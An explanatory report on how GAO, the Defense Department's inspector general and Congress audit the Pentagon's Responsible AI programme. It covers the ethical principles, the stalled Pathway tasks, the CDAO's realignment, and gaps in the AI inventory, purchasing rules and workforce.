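# GAO and Congressional Oversight of Responsible AI in the US Department of Defense

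## What the Pentagon promised and who checks it

The United States Department of Defense (DOD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) in February 2020 and published a plan for putting them into practice in 2022. It calls this approach Responsible AI. Several overseers have since examined whether the department kept to it: the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress; the department's inspector general; and the congressional committees that write defence law and budgets. They also have to judge whether the people responsible have had enough staff and authority to carry it out.

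DOD officials counted 378 AI "use cases" in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of the Responsible AI programme published on October 14, 2026. A use case is a specific situation in which the department uses AI. A well-known example is Maven, a project begun in 2017 whose software picks out objects in imagery and video so that analysts know where to look. The office in charge of responsible use had filled three of its 10 authorised posts in February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

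### Principles, tenets and tasks

The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, spent 15 months drafting the principles and consulted AI experts, current and former DOD leaders and the public, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. The principles apply to both combat and noncombat uses. The examples below are invented and all involve a program that spots vehicles in drone video.

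- Responsible: DOD personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. An officer who orders a strike on a vehicle cannot pass the blame to the program that flagged it.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. Developers check whether the program makes more mistakes with the vehicles of one region than with those of another.
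- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and how it came about, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. After an error, an investigator can find out which images went into the training data.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. A unit that wants to use a desert-tested program over a city needs new tests first.
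- Governable: engineers build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or switch off if they misbehave.

Much of what the Pentagon promised depends on words like "appropriate" and "deliberate", which an auditor cannot easily assess. Two later documents gave auditors more that they could assess.

In May 2021 the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum from the Deputy Secretary, its second-ranking official, and added six "foundational tenets" for carrying them out. The first is governance, which means oversight structures in each part of DOD and across the whole department. These could include a review board for a service's AI projects. "Warfighter trust" covers training and testing, including showing users how confident an algorithm is in its answer. The tenet on products and acquisition covers the tools and policies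 that staff use when building or buying a system, which could include a risk checklist for programme managers. Requirements validation puts Responsible AI into the formal statement of what a new system must do, for instance as a maximum error rate. The last two tenets are cooperation with allies, universities and industry, for instance on shared test methods, and a workforce with the right training, which might include a course for contracting officers.

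The Deputy Secretary also created the Responsible AI Working Council, a forum of colonel-level officers and civilians of similar rank from across the department, and told it to turn the tenets into a plan with actions, timelines and, where applicable, metrics. The final version was due within 150 days, which meant October 2021. DOD published it in 2022 as the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, or the Pathway for short. It consists of 64 tasks, called lines of effort, grouped by tenet and divided among named DOD organisations. One of the first that DOD finished, CDAO officials told GAO, was for each component to appoint or hire a lead for Responsible AI. (A component is a part of DOD such as a military service, a combatant command or a defence agency.)

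The Pathway is the easiest part of the standard to check because an auditor can count finished tasks. But the tasks mostly concern the tools, processes and resources that staff need to apply the principles. DOD could complete all 64 and still field a program that fails in city streets. It is also possible that a well-run programme office might build a sound system with half the tasks unfinished.

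### Who sets the rules and who carries them out

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) is in charge of Responsible AI at the Department of Defense. "CDAO" also refers to the officer's staff. Under the department's charter directive for the office, *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), the CDAO leads policy on AI assurance, including how the department applies the AI Ethical Principles. The officer can issue department-wide instructions but must first coordinate them with the other offices concerned.

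CDAO's Responsible AI Division is charged with building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and with removing policy obstacles. A policy branch checks use cases against existing rules to find gaps, and another branch plans to collect lessons from the components.

The components carry out most of the tasks in the Pathway and must identify the necessary funding and staff themselves. GAO describes this arrangement as centralised guidance with decentralised implementation. It suits a department whose parts use AI for very different things. But CDAO is answerable for a programme whose resources come largely from the components' budgets, so its standing inside the Pentagon matters a good deal.

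That standing changed on August 14, 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The Under Secretary's office took over "authority, direction, and control", DefenseScoop reported. Until then, the CDAO had reported to the Deputy Secretary, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, and could take the matter straight to that office if a military service neglected one of its tasks. The CDAO now reports through the Under Secretary.

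Feinberg's stated reasons were speed and unity. One official would be in charge of AI strategy, development and implementation, and research would be closer to operational use. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Re-alignment to USD(R&E) Accelerates AI Transformation at DoD* (2025) likewise presented the move as a step towards an "AI-first enterprise". But the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called it "an effective demotion" and quoted Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of CDAO's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Shanahan argued that, whatever the intent, the force would conclude that "This isn't a priority." Both sides may be right, because putting AI policy next to research may well get systems to units faster but does little to help an office that sometimes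 has to tell more powerful organisations to stop and test.

The department has been slow to update its own rules. Feinberg gave the Under Secretary three months to recommend updates to the charter and 60 days to produce a new AI strategy, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. A year later, in August 2026, officials were still coordinating the charter revisions and expected to finish by April 2027, according to status notes attached to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier audit of DOD's AI strategies and inventory. As written, the 2024 charter has the CDAO reporting directly to the Secretary of Defense.

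### How the January 2026 strategy changed the standard

The Secretary signed a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026, setting the goal of an "AI-first" force in every component (Department of War, 2026). The department described military AI as a race, driven by the pace of commercial AI, in which "speed wins". The Secretary judged moving too slowly to be a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and therefore wanted officials to weigh risks as they would in wartime. He also wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive any requirement that does not come from statute.

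One passage addresses Responsible AI directly, under a heading that calls for less "Utopian Idealism" and more "Hard-Nosed Realism". It requires the models that DOD buys to be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. A usage policy is an AI company's list of what customers may not do with its product. To remove such limits, the Secretary gave acquisition officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services, so that the law, rather than the supplier, determines how DOD may use them.

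The 2020 principles govern how DOD's own people test, document, supervise and switch off the systems they field. The 2026 passage covers what suppliers may build into a model or forbid in a contract, so a system could satisfy it completely without anyone having tested the system for its intended use. DOD's argument about speed has also changed. In the Pathway, DOD argued that Responsible AI speeds adoption because people take up tools they trust, and GAO still reasons this way. The 2026 strategy lists test and evaluation, along with contracting and hiring, among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers".

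The older documents still stand, at least on paper. The Secretary did not rescind the principles, the 2021 memorandum or the Pathway, but told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the new strategy. In October 2026, GAO still treated the Pathway as the document that assigns responsibilities. Congress has also given the principles some basis in law. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a requirement that DOD's new framework for assessing AI models cover compliance with them. This could matter because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute, though it seems able to waive the principles, tenets and Pathway as departmental policy.

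President Trump added further requirements in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to adopt AI faster while ensuring that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it keeps commanders accountable for lawful use. The memorandum thus keeps much of the "reliable" and "governable" principles. It keeps less of "equitable", which covered unintended bias of any kind, whereas the bias the President ruled out is ideological. The President also rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, the previous directive on the subject, and gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons.

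### The overseers and how an audit works

GAO can examine DOD's records, interview its officials and publish its findings, but it cannot order the department to do anything. The inspector general works inside DOD and also issues recommendations. Its position is slightly awkward because the 2021 memorandum gave it a seat on the Working Council, a body an evaluator would want to examine. In the DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness* of CDAO's AI governance and purchasing, a recommendation is "resolved" when managers have agreed to act or have proposed a suitable remedy, and "closed" only when the inspector general has verified the correction.

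Forcing the Pentagon to act is left to Congress. The House and Senate Armed Services committees write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises spending, and the Appropriations committees provide the money. Congress can also decide by law whom the head of a Pentagon office reports to. The Defense Innovation Unit, another Pentagon technology office, had once sat under Research and Engineering, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the fiscal 2024 NDAA made its director report directly to the Secretary of Defense. Congress could do the same for the CDAO.

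A GAO audit often begins with a request in the report that a congressional committee publishes alongside its version of the NDAA. The report explains the bill and is not law. Senate Report 118-188, which accompanied a bill for the fiscal 2025 NDAA, contained a provision for GAO to review how DOD was implementing and overseeing its Responsible AI guidance. GAO's work ran from September 2024 to October 2026, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit by the news site Bot Mutiny. CDAO's move and the new strategy both came during that period, so GAO was reviewing a programme while its leadership and official meaning changed.

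GAO assesses some of what it finds against its own AI Accountability Framework, which it drew up in 2021 after bringing together experts from government, industry and nonprofit organisations. *GAO Develops Framework to Guide AI Accountability* (Martin, 2021) describes the framework as a tool for auditors and outside examiners as well as agencies. Its four parts are governance, which covers who is responsible and for what goals; data, which covers the quality and origin of what goes into a system; performance, which covers whether the system does its job; and monitoring, which covers whether it continues to do so. DOD included all four in its 2023 strategy for data and AI, after GAO recommended that it consider them.

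Before publishing a report, GAO sends DOD a draft, and the department replies that it concurs, partially concurs or does not concur with each recommendation. Bot Mutiny reports that DOD concurred by email with both recommendations in the October 2026 audit. In an earlier review of the AI workforce, the department partially concurred with a recommendation to set a timeline for defining and identifying that workforce, and later told GAO that it would need extra money to comply fully.

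Agreeing to a recommendation is easy, so the follow-up matters more. GAO keeps a public record of every recommendation and marks it open, partially addressed or closed as implemented. DOD concurred with all seven recommendations in the 2022 audit, which also began with a committee report, and GAO has closed six. The seventh, for guidance on who does what when DOD organisations collaborate on AI, is still open more than four years after DOD agreed to it. In September 2024 officials expected to publish a charter that October and a fuller directive afterwards. The charter came out in November 2024, but the directive had not appeared by the time the 2025 realignment meant the charter had to be revised.

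A closed recommendation can make a program look more successful than it was. GAO had asked for a roadmap for bringing users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. DOD produced a roadmap but later dropped the platform and adopted alternatives. GAO reasonably closed the recommendation as implemented because the department had met its intent.

When an agency leaves recommendations open for years, GAO can instead make a recommendation to Congress, which it calls a "matter for congressional consideration". Congress is free to ignore it. In October 2026 GAO issued one concerning DOD, proposing that Congress consider directing the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI-related issues, including the 2022 recommendation on collaboration.

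## Auditing the AI inventory, purchasing rules and workforce

To judge whether DOD follows its AI Ethical Principles, an overseer needs a list of the department's AI systems, contracts that set out what suppliers must deliver and prove, and some idea of who works on the systems. An auditor cannot check whether a system is traceable if no list includes it. A programme office will struggle to show that a model is reliable if the contract set no performance standard, and DOD cannot train AI staff it has not identified. GAO examined these subjects in five reports between February 2022 and April 2026 and made 15 recommendations to DOD and the military departments. They agreed wholly or partly with all 15, and GAO had closed six by the summer of 2026.

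### Counting the systems

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center reported DOD's first AI inventory to Congress in April 2021. GAO used the inventory, along with interviews at more than 20 DOD organisations, for its February 2022 review of AI in weapon systems. Most of the AI for warfighting was still in development. Developers were working mainly on AI to analyse intelligence, run aircraft and ships without human operators, and recommend battlefield moves such as where to send troops. An appendix to the review broke down the inventory's projects by DOD component.

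The following month GAO reported that the inventory itself was incomplete. DOD had left out classified activities, for instance, which may well include some of the uses that most need oversight. Officials said later phases would address the gaps, but GAO found that they had no overall plan showing every requirement and milestone for completing the inventory. Outsiders cannot judge the method because DOD deemed it sensitive, along with the plans for later phases, and GAO left both out of the public report.

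Congress also lacked full financial information. DOD requested $874 million to develop AI in fiscal 2022, up from $841 million the year before, but an official at the Joint AI Center told GAO that neither request covered all of the department's AI investments. In December 2023, Alissa Czyz, a GAO director, said that Congress and DOD decision makers still lacked complete information on the number of AI activities and their funding, according to DefenseScoop's *Government watchdog prepares to assess Pentagon’s revamped AI strategy* (2023).

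DOD agreed to produce the missing plan and told GAO to expect it by the end of 2022. It eventually did so because an October 2023 executive order on AI led the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to ask how the department would capture its AI investments. DOD's answer included a roadmap with milestones and completion dates, and GAO closed the recommendation. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025.

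Most executive agencies have to maintain and publish an inventory of their AI use cases. DOD is exempt, although it was taking some steps to track its AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). GAO found most of the civilian examples for that audit in public inventories and news reports. Because of the exemption, it reviewed DOD's AI by working with officials through a classified list of more than 200 "AI-related activities", which journalists and researchers cannot do.

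The 378 use cases that DOD reported in February 2026 can't be read as growth from either those 200 activities or the 2021 inventory, because the inventory counted projects, the classified list counted activities and the latest figure counts use cases. If the Army developed one program for recognising vehicles, and three commands used it for guarding a base, protecting convoys and choosing targets, that could be one project but three use cases. A research project that no unit has adopted could be one project and no use case, and in 2022 most of DOD's warfighting AI was still in development.

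Coverage and definitions cause further problems. The 2021 inventory left out classified work, while the list of 200 was itself classified. DOD issued a common AI vocabulary in September 2023, more than two years after it compiled the inventory, so components could have disagreed about what to include. For example, GAO describes rules-based software that diagnoses faults in aircraft as the oldest type of AI, but in the same review it uses "AI" to mean machine learning unless otherwise noted. A component could reasonably have counted such software or left it out.

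An overseer could ask for the list behind the figure of 378, draw a sample and check how many of the sampled systems have a test report. But the overseer could not tell from the figure how fast DOD's use of AI is growing, or how much of it is missing from the list.

### Buying AI without common rules

For its June 2023 report on purchasing, GAO asked 13 private companies with experience designing and deploying AI how they acquire it. Some stressed the need to settle intellectual property and data rights when negotiating a contract. A buyer that neglects this may later be unable to share a model's output or move the work to another supplier. GAO later found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not give its federal and state partners the results from a tool that assesses disaster damage from aerial images, because it had not obtained certain data rights at the outset.

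In 2023, DOD had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and no timeline for producing any. The military services had no guidance of their own, though their officials thought it would help. The only existing guidance was informal. For example, Tradewind, a marketplace overseen by the CDAO and meant to speed up AI purchases, had several documents on intellectual property and data rights.

GAO recommended that the CDAO make department-wide guidance a priority, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force each write their own guidance after DOD had issued the department-wide version. All four agreed with the recommendations. The order was sensible because it would stop the services from writing rules that conflicted with the department's, but it also gave them a good reason to wait for the CDAO.

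The Army, Navy and Air Force have waited for the CDAO's strategy. The CDAO published a strategy for adopting data and AI in November 2023, with some guidance for components, and GAO marks the department-wide recommendation as partially addressed. In May 2025 a "decision aid" appendix to that strategy was still in internal review. The Army said in autumn 2023 that it would update its AI roadmap once the CDAO's strategy came out, and by March 2025 it had given GAO no further timeline. In February 2025 the Navy promised an update within 90 days of the strategy and said that several of its systems commands had already started drafting policy. The Air Force told GAO in November 2024 that it expected to finish by January 2026, after the CDAO had issued its strategy.

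The CDAO had already published a strategy by then, so the Navy and Air Force were presumably waiting for something more specific, perhaps the appendix. January 2026 has passed, but GAO's entry for the Air Force still dates from November 2024.

The Pathway also directed the CDAO to work with two other Pentagon offices to develop an Acquisition Toolkit, with standard language for solicitations and contract clauses on testing, performance monitoring and data rights. The toolkit was reportedly still under development in September 2025, more than three years after DOD published the Pathway. By contrast, the Secretary gave officials only 180 days to add the "any lawful use" language. The department's leaders are evidently willing to impose a common contract term on a deadline when they want one.

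GAO's April 2026 audit gives some idea of how DOD has managed without common rules. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at DOD, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. The sample is too small to represent federal purchasing as a whole, but GAO reviewed 44 contracts and agreements in detail. Four of the acquisitions were DOD's: Maven; NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot; Project Linchpin, which provides the Army with AI infrastructure and testing; and Cyclops, targeting software for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle.

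DOD first funded Project Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials then found they could not hold suppliers accountable for the weekly deliveries the project depended on. They have since been adding metrics and requirements for model performance before awarding follow-on contracts. They also gave several companies small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases. Officials had more difficulty with data rights. They held a two-day summit with lawyers and contracting staff to work out which rights they needed, and afterwards still wanted more training on the clauses.

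The Army received proposals for AI licences for the XM-30 at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million annually on top of the cost of the vehicles. It rejected them over the price and is looking for cheaper licensing. Officials at Project Linchpin told GAO that government buyers often budget for training a model but forget the computing infrastructure needed to run it.

The lack of common guidance matters more when DOD buys outside the usual federal purchasing regulations. In July 2025 the department signed "other transaction" agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with four leading AI companies. Such agreements are flexible and attract companies that do not normally work for the government. But they do not always include the standard clauses, such as those that let officials examine a contractor's costs, so officials must decide which protections to write in. GAO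 has previously found that agencies using these agreements risk losing accountability and transparency.

Maven's staff had learned useful lessons, but no DOD policy required them to record those lessons for others. The other three agencies had no such requirement either. Veterans Affairs abandoned a tool for detecting suicide risk because the improvement was too small to justify the cost, and it kept no record of the lessons even though it was buying other AI for suicide prevention. In April 2025, OMB had directed agencies to share what they learned, including contract language, through an online repository that GSA would build. Agencies had until December 29, 2025 to bring their AI policies into line with OMB's guidance.

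GAO recommended that DOD's Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases and submit them to the repository. DOD concurred, but in July 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open and had not confirmed any action. This is a smaller request than the guidance GAO sought in 2023, and DOD could probably meet it without waiting for the CDAO.

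### Finding the AI workforce

Officials at every agency in the April 2026 audit said they had trouble getting access to data scientists, software engineers and other experts who could define requirements and judge bids. In a December 2023 report, GAO had already tried to determine how many such people DOD employs.

According to GAO, DOD normally defines a workforce by describing it precisely enough to decide who belongs, then identifies its members with codes in its personnel data systems. Federal job codes already exist for computer science and data science, but they don't reliably show who works on AI. A computer scientist may never work on it, while an intelligence analyst may spend all day labelling images to train a model. DOD therefore drew up AI "work roles", meaning sets of tasks and the skills they require, much as it had for its cyber workforce. It had not decided who would enter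 the roles in the data systems, create a qualification programme and update the guidance, and it had set no dates for this work.

As a result, DOD could not establish who should count as an AI worker, which positions require AI skills, what state the workforce was in or what it would need in future, according to a summary of the findings in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. This makes staffing claims hard to check. Overseers can compare the three posts the Responsible AI Division had filled with the 10 DOD had authorised, but they cannot make the same comparison for the department's whole AI workforce.

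GAO recommended that DOD assign responsibility for the remaining steps, set a timeline for them and align its main personnel plan, the Human Capital Operating Plan, with its wider strategy. DOD partially concurred with all three recommendations and proposed revisions. GAO made some clarifications but kept all three. In a corrective action plan sent to GAO in August 2024, DOD now fully agreed with the recommendation on responsibility and expected to finish assigning it by the end of March 2027. It planned to finish coding its AI work roles six months earlier, by September 2026, but needed extra money to carry out the timeline recommendation in full.

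The 2024–2025 edition of DOD's personnel plan included pilot schemes for recruiting AI talent, with measures such as time to hire, and GAO marked its recommendation on the plan as partially addressed. GAO's latest notes on all three recommendations date from September 2025, when DOD had sent nothing further. Bot Mutiny reports that the October 2026 audit described the workforce recommendations as still open in May 2026. DOD's target date for the coding has since passed.

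### What a closed recommendation proves

The March 2022, June 2023 and December 2023 reports together contain 14 recommendations. The table shows the status of each as listed on GAO's web pages in August 2026.

| GAO report | Closed | Partially addressed | Open | Date of latest information on those not closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies, inventory and collaboration (March 2022) | 6 | 0 | 1 | August 2026 |
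| Purchasing (June 2023) | 0 | 1 | 3 | November 2024 to May 2025 |
| Workforce (December 2023) | 0 | 1 | 2 | September 2025 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 6 | |

DOD had completed 43% of the recommendations, or 40% if one adds the April 2026 recommendation on lessons learned. All six completed recommendations came from the oldest report. In December 2023, Czyz told DefenseScoop that all seven of the 2022 recommendations were still open. Only one of the eight recommendations that GAO had not closed had an update from 2026, so DOD may have done more than the table shows. The Air Force, for instance, could have issued its purchasing guidance on time without GAO having recorded it.

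A recommendation marked "implemented" may concern a program that DOD no longer runs. The recommendation for a Joint Common Foundation roadmap has that status, but officials had merged the platform's key parts with Advana, another DOD platform, by January 2023, and the CDAO told GAO in September 2025 that the department no longer supported the Foundation.

GAO had weaker grounds for closing the recommendation on strategy. In 2022 GAO compared nine DOD strategies and plans with the features of a comprehensive strategy. All nine set out goals, but none fully covered risk or resources and investments. Five omitted risk altogether, and four omitted resources and investments. GAO recommended that DOD require future strategies to include all the features. It closed the recommendation after the 2023 strategy incorporated the four parts of GAO's AI Accountability Framework, which GAO said "overlap"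 with the features. Its explanation does not mention resources or investments, the area in which the Responsible AI programme later ran short. GAO likewise closed a recommendation for guidance with key performance indicators after DOD promised to establish indicators and described how it would develop them.

GAO closed its 2022 recommendation on common AI terminology because the CDAO had issued a memorandum on AI vocabulary in September 2023, but the department has yet to adopt a common language for its AI staff. DOD's plans still use inconsistent terms, including "innovation workforce" and "digital talent", which is one reason GAO has not closed the workforce recommendation on the personnel plan.

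GAO mostly asked DOD for documents, and DOD mostly supplied them, so closing recommendations does not mean that GAO is too lenient. A closed recommendation is good evidence that the department did roughly what GAO recommended, but much weaker evidence that staff buy, test or use AI any differently.

The CDAO could issue most of those documents itself, but the unfinished work tends to need agreement among several organisations, money, or both. The clearest example is the last open recommendation from 2022. GAO surveyed officials across 39 organisations about how they worked together on AI, and found that DOD had identified leaders but had not finished defining everyone else's roles and responsibilities. The directive that is supposed to define them would be the natural place to settle who writes purchasing rules and who tracks AI staff. DOD now expects to complete the directive by April 2027.

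## Auditing the Responsible AI programme

Like GAO, DOD's inspector general was waiting for the department to settle responsibilities for AI. The inspector general's evaluation of how CDAO governs AI, published in November 2024, mostly concerned overdue documents. GAO's October 2026 audit of the Responsible AI programme itself covered how much of the Pathway DOD had finished, how many people were working on the rest, and whether ten AI projects were following the tenets.

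### The inspector general's evaluation

The inspector general set out to assess CDAO's strategy and policy work and how it bought and developed AI products. DoD OIG explained that the team decided during the evaluation that policy needed attention first and dropped the rest, leaving purchasing for a possible later evaluation. The title still mentions an "acquisition process", but the findings don't cover one.

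DOD had created CDAO by merging four organisations. In February 2022 the Deputy Secretary told the new office and the Pentagon's administrative office to issue a charter by June 1. In June 2024 the charter and the accompanying instruction on AI policy were still drafts. CDAO had also not finished the implementation plan that the department's 2023 data and AI strategy required.

Officials said the plan was delayed because the strategy had taken longer than expected. They also said that the charter needed a lot of coordination across the department and that the administrative office was short of staff to publish policy. Officials at CDAO and at the office of the Chief Information Officer, who oversees the department's information technology, told the evaluators that the lack of policy had caused confusion about CDAO's role.

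The inspector general concluded that DOD "may not be" achieving the full benefits of AI. The caution was appropriate because the evaluation covered strategy and policy and could not establish whether the delay had made any AI system worse. The evaluators were more concerned with missed benefits than with ethics, but they described the Responsible AI Toolkit, which CDAO built under the Pathway to help project teams compare their work with the AI Ethical Principles. CDAO calls the toolkit a voluntary process, so a team can presumably ignore it without breaking any rule.

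The evaluation made two recommendations, which CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with. The first was to publish the implementation plan, including how DOD organisations would work together to create performance measures. The evaluators closed it after CDAO sent them a newly approved plan. The second was to clarify existing guidance and approve both the charter and the instruction. The inspector general said it would stay open until DOD published both documents and included key AI terms in them. The charter came out the same month, about 29 months late, which left the instruction as the main remaining requirement. The instruction may be the same document as the fuller directive that GAO was still awaiting in August 2026.

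The closed recommendation also deserves some scepticism, because CDAO satisfied it with a plan for creating measures rather than the measures themselves. Representatives of 44 DOD organisations had already met twice in spring 2024 to work on metrics for the strategy. But GAO's later audit found that CDAO still had no metrics for implementing Responsible AI itself, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026).

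### Stuck at 35 tasks

CDAO did track the number of finished tasks. Its records showed that 35 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort (55%) were complete and 29 were incomplete in April 2026, nearly four years after DOD published the plan.

The Department of Defense's *FY 2024 Annual Performance Report* (2025) put completion at 54.69% for the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. That matches 35 of 64 tasks, the same count as in the later figure, so on DOD's own numbers the programme made no net progress in about 18 months. It's possible that officials finished some tasks and reopened others, or that nobody kept the records up to date.

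DOD's target for fiscal 2024 was 56%, or 36 of 64 tasks. The department called the target "essentially met", and a shortfall of one task is trivial, but DOD had still not reached this September 2024 target by April 2026.

CDAO also justified counting the target as achieved by saying that the Responsible AI Division and its partners had finished all the tasks they led. If this is literally true, the 29 remaining tasks belonged to other components of the department, which the division could only press and help. The statement could also refer only to the tasks due that year. If other components are causing the delay, hiring more staff for the division would do much less to speed up the Pathway.

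The count is also a poor measure of whether DOD's systems are trustworthy. DOD officials listed their main achievements for fiscal 2024 as adding Responsible AI principles to the department's planning guidance, setting up a department-wide "community of interest" and starting pilots of the toolkit. These are reasonable steps, but the last two would count as done even if the community's members rarely talked to one another and the teams trying the toolkit didn't find it useful.

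The percentage of tasks completed also gives each task the same weight. If one task were to set up a mailing list and another to write a testing standard for target recognition, finishing either would add 1.6 percentage points. An official who wants to raise the figure quickly will do the easy tasks first, so the second half of the Pathway could well be harder than the first.

DOD's official objective was to ensure responsible "behavior, processes, and outcomes", but the completion figure covers processes at best. To learn about outcomes, CDAO could measure how many systems in use have passed a test under their operating conditions, how often their error rates exceed the agreed limit, or how long staff take to fix or withdraw a failing system. These figures would be harder to collect, particularly for an office of three people. They would also require a reliable list of systems, and DOD reported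 delays in creating a common repository of use cases.

### Three staff and a lapsed council

In a 2023 memorandum, DOD authorised 10 positions for the Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist. Seven were still vacant in February 2026, but GAO did not identify which ones, so outsiders can't tell whether the division was missing engineers, programme managers or the ethicist.

CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while the office was restructuring after its move under Research and Engineering. GAO found that the shortage had hindered CDAO from taking further steps on Responsible AI, Oliverio reported. CDAO officials also said that the count of 378 use cases relied on available data and that the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Even 378 is 126 use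 cases for each of the division's three staff. The division doesn't have to review them all, since the components do most of the work, but three people could not give many project teams detailed help.

Staffing was also part of the reason the Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that the division had been unable to organise meetings because of other priorities, such as a generative AI toolkit and work on resources for managing AI risk across the government.

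The Department of Defense's earlier *Statement on DoD 2024* supports the second part of that explanation, though perhaps not independently. In it, officials described co-chairing a White House working group on risk management, which was adapting DoD's toolkit for other federal agencies, partly to help them comply with the now-rescinded National Security Memorandum-25. So the staff had real work to do, some of it on Responsible AI. Still, it is a little odd that a team responsible for coordinating the Pentagon spent time helping civilian agencies while its own council was not meeting.

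Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". Bot Mutiny reported that Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their work on the Pathway. Air Force officials were building their own governance structure and struggled to find out how other components had done it. The likely result was duplicated effort and slower progress. This is consistent with the completion figure not changing over the same period, but GAO's findings don't establish that the lapse caused the stall.

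DOD had planned to strengthen reporting and accountability from the components' Responsible AI leads in fiscal 2025. The council was an obvious place to do this, but it did not meet for most of that fiscal year.

The council has met again since August 2025, but it still has no charter defining its responsibilities or how often it should meet, so GAO considers it "at risk of lapsing again". A charter that required quarterly meetings, for example, would let an auditor detect a lapse by asking for four sets of minutes a year. But a charter would not provide anyone to organise the meetings, and the lack of an organiser seems to have been the problem in 2024.

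### What ten components reported

GAO also surveyed ten Defense Department components between June 12 and August 14, 2025, to find out what was happening in actual AI projects. Five were military services: the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Space Force and Air Force. Two were combatant commands, Cyber Command and Special Operations Command, and the other three were the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Each answered for one use case. The cases included automatic target recognition, which finds likely targets in sensor data, and "agentic" AI, which can carry out a series of steps without someone approving each one.

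The survey closed on the day Feinberg moved CDAO under Research and Engineering, about five months before the new AI strategy. The answers therefore describe the situation before either change, although GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026.

| Subject of the question | Responses from the 10 components |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies in guidance | 9 had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | 7 had taken steps to set them up |
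| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said the use case had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 said it would happen, 3 did not know |
| Risks in an operational environment | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |

The components did best on governance, a tenet that all ten had taken at least one step to apply. But the questions about oversight bodies and activities covered what the components had put in guidance, and a component can establish a review board in guidance before the board reviews anything.

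The four use cases without matching requirements are more worrying. If an aim isn't in the requirements, engineers don't have to build it and testers don't have to check it, and DOD could have the same trouble holding suppliers to account as it had with Maven. Nine components had or were creating oversight bodies and four reported no matching requirements, so at least three had or were creating a board for a project whose requirements included nothing from the tenets for it to enforce.

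Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO's Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, says that some of the projects were at an early stage. A team might reasonably leave the details of monitoring until later, but monitoring often requires engineers to record inputs and outputs from the start, and adding this to a finished system can be expensive.

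The four offices that had identified no risks in using their systems in operations are a greater concern than the six that had identified some, because a careful office looks for risks. The four may have had low-risk systems, not yet reached the stage of a risk assessment, or not looked very hard. The count does not distinguish between these explanations.

GAO warned that ten cases cannot show how common any of these problems are across the department. The ten are under 3% of the 378 known use cases, and they are not a random sample, because GAO chose particular components and asked about one case in each. Even in a random sample, a result of four in ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74% for the true share. One case is also a poor guide to a component as large as the Army, which could have a carefully run targeting project and a carelessly run office chatbot project,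 or the reverse. Respondents were also describing their own components' work, which gave them some reason to be generous.

The survey can still show that a problem exists. Four projects, all in major parts of the military or its intelligence agencies, had no requirements that matched a set of tenets then four years old. Congress can ask why without a representative sample, but it would need one to conclude that 40% of the Pentagon's AI has the same defect.

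Written comments from the components help explain why the tenets are difficult to apply. A Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The military keeps classified networks separate from ordinary ones, so staff can't open an unclassified web-based tool from a classified network, and they may not be able to describe a secret system in that tool. Until someone installs and approves a version for the classified network, teams working on some of the most sensitive systems will have less help than other teams.

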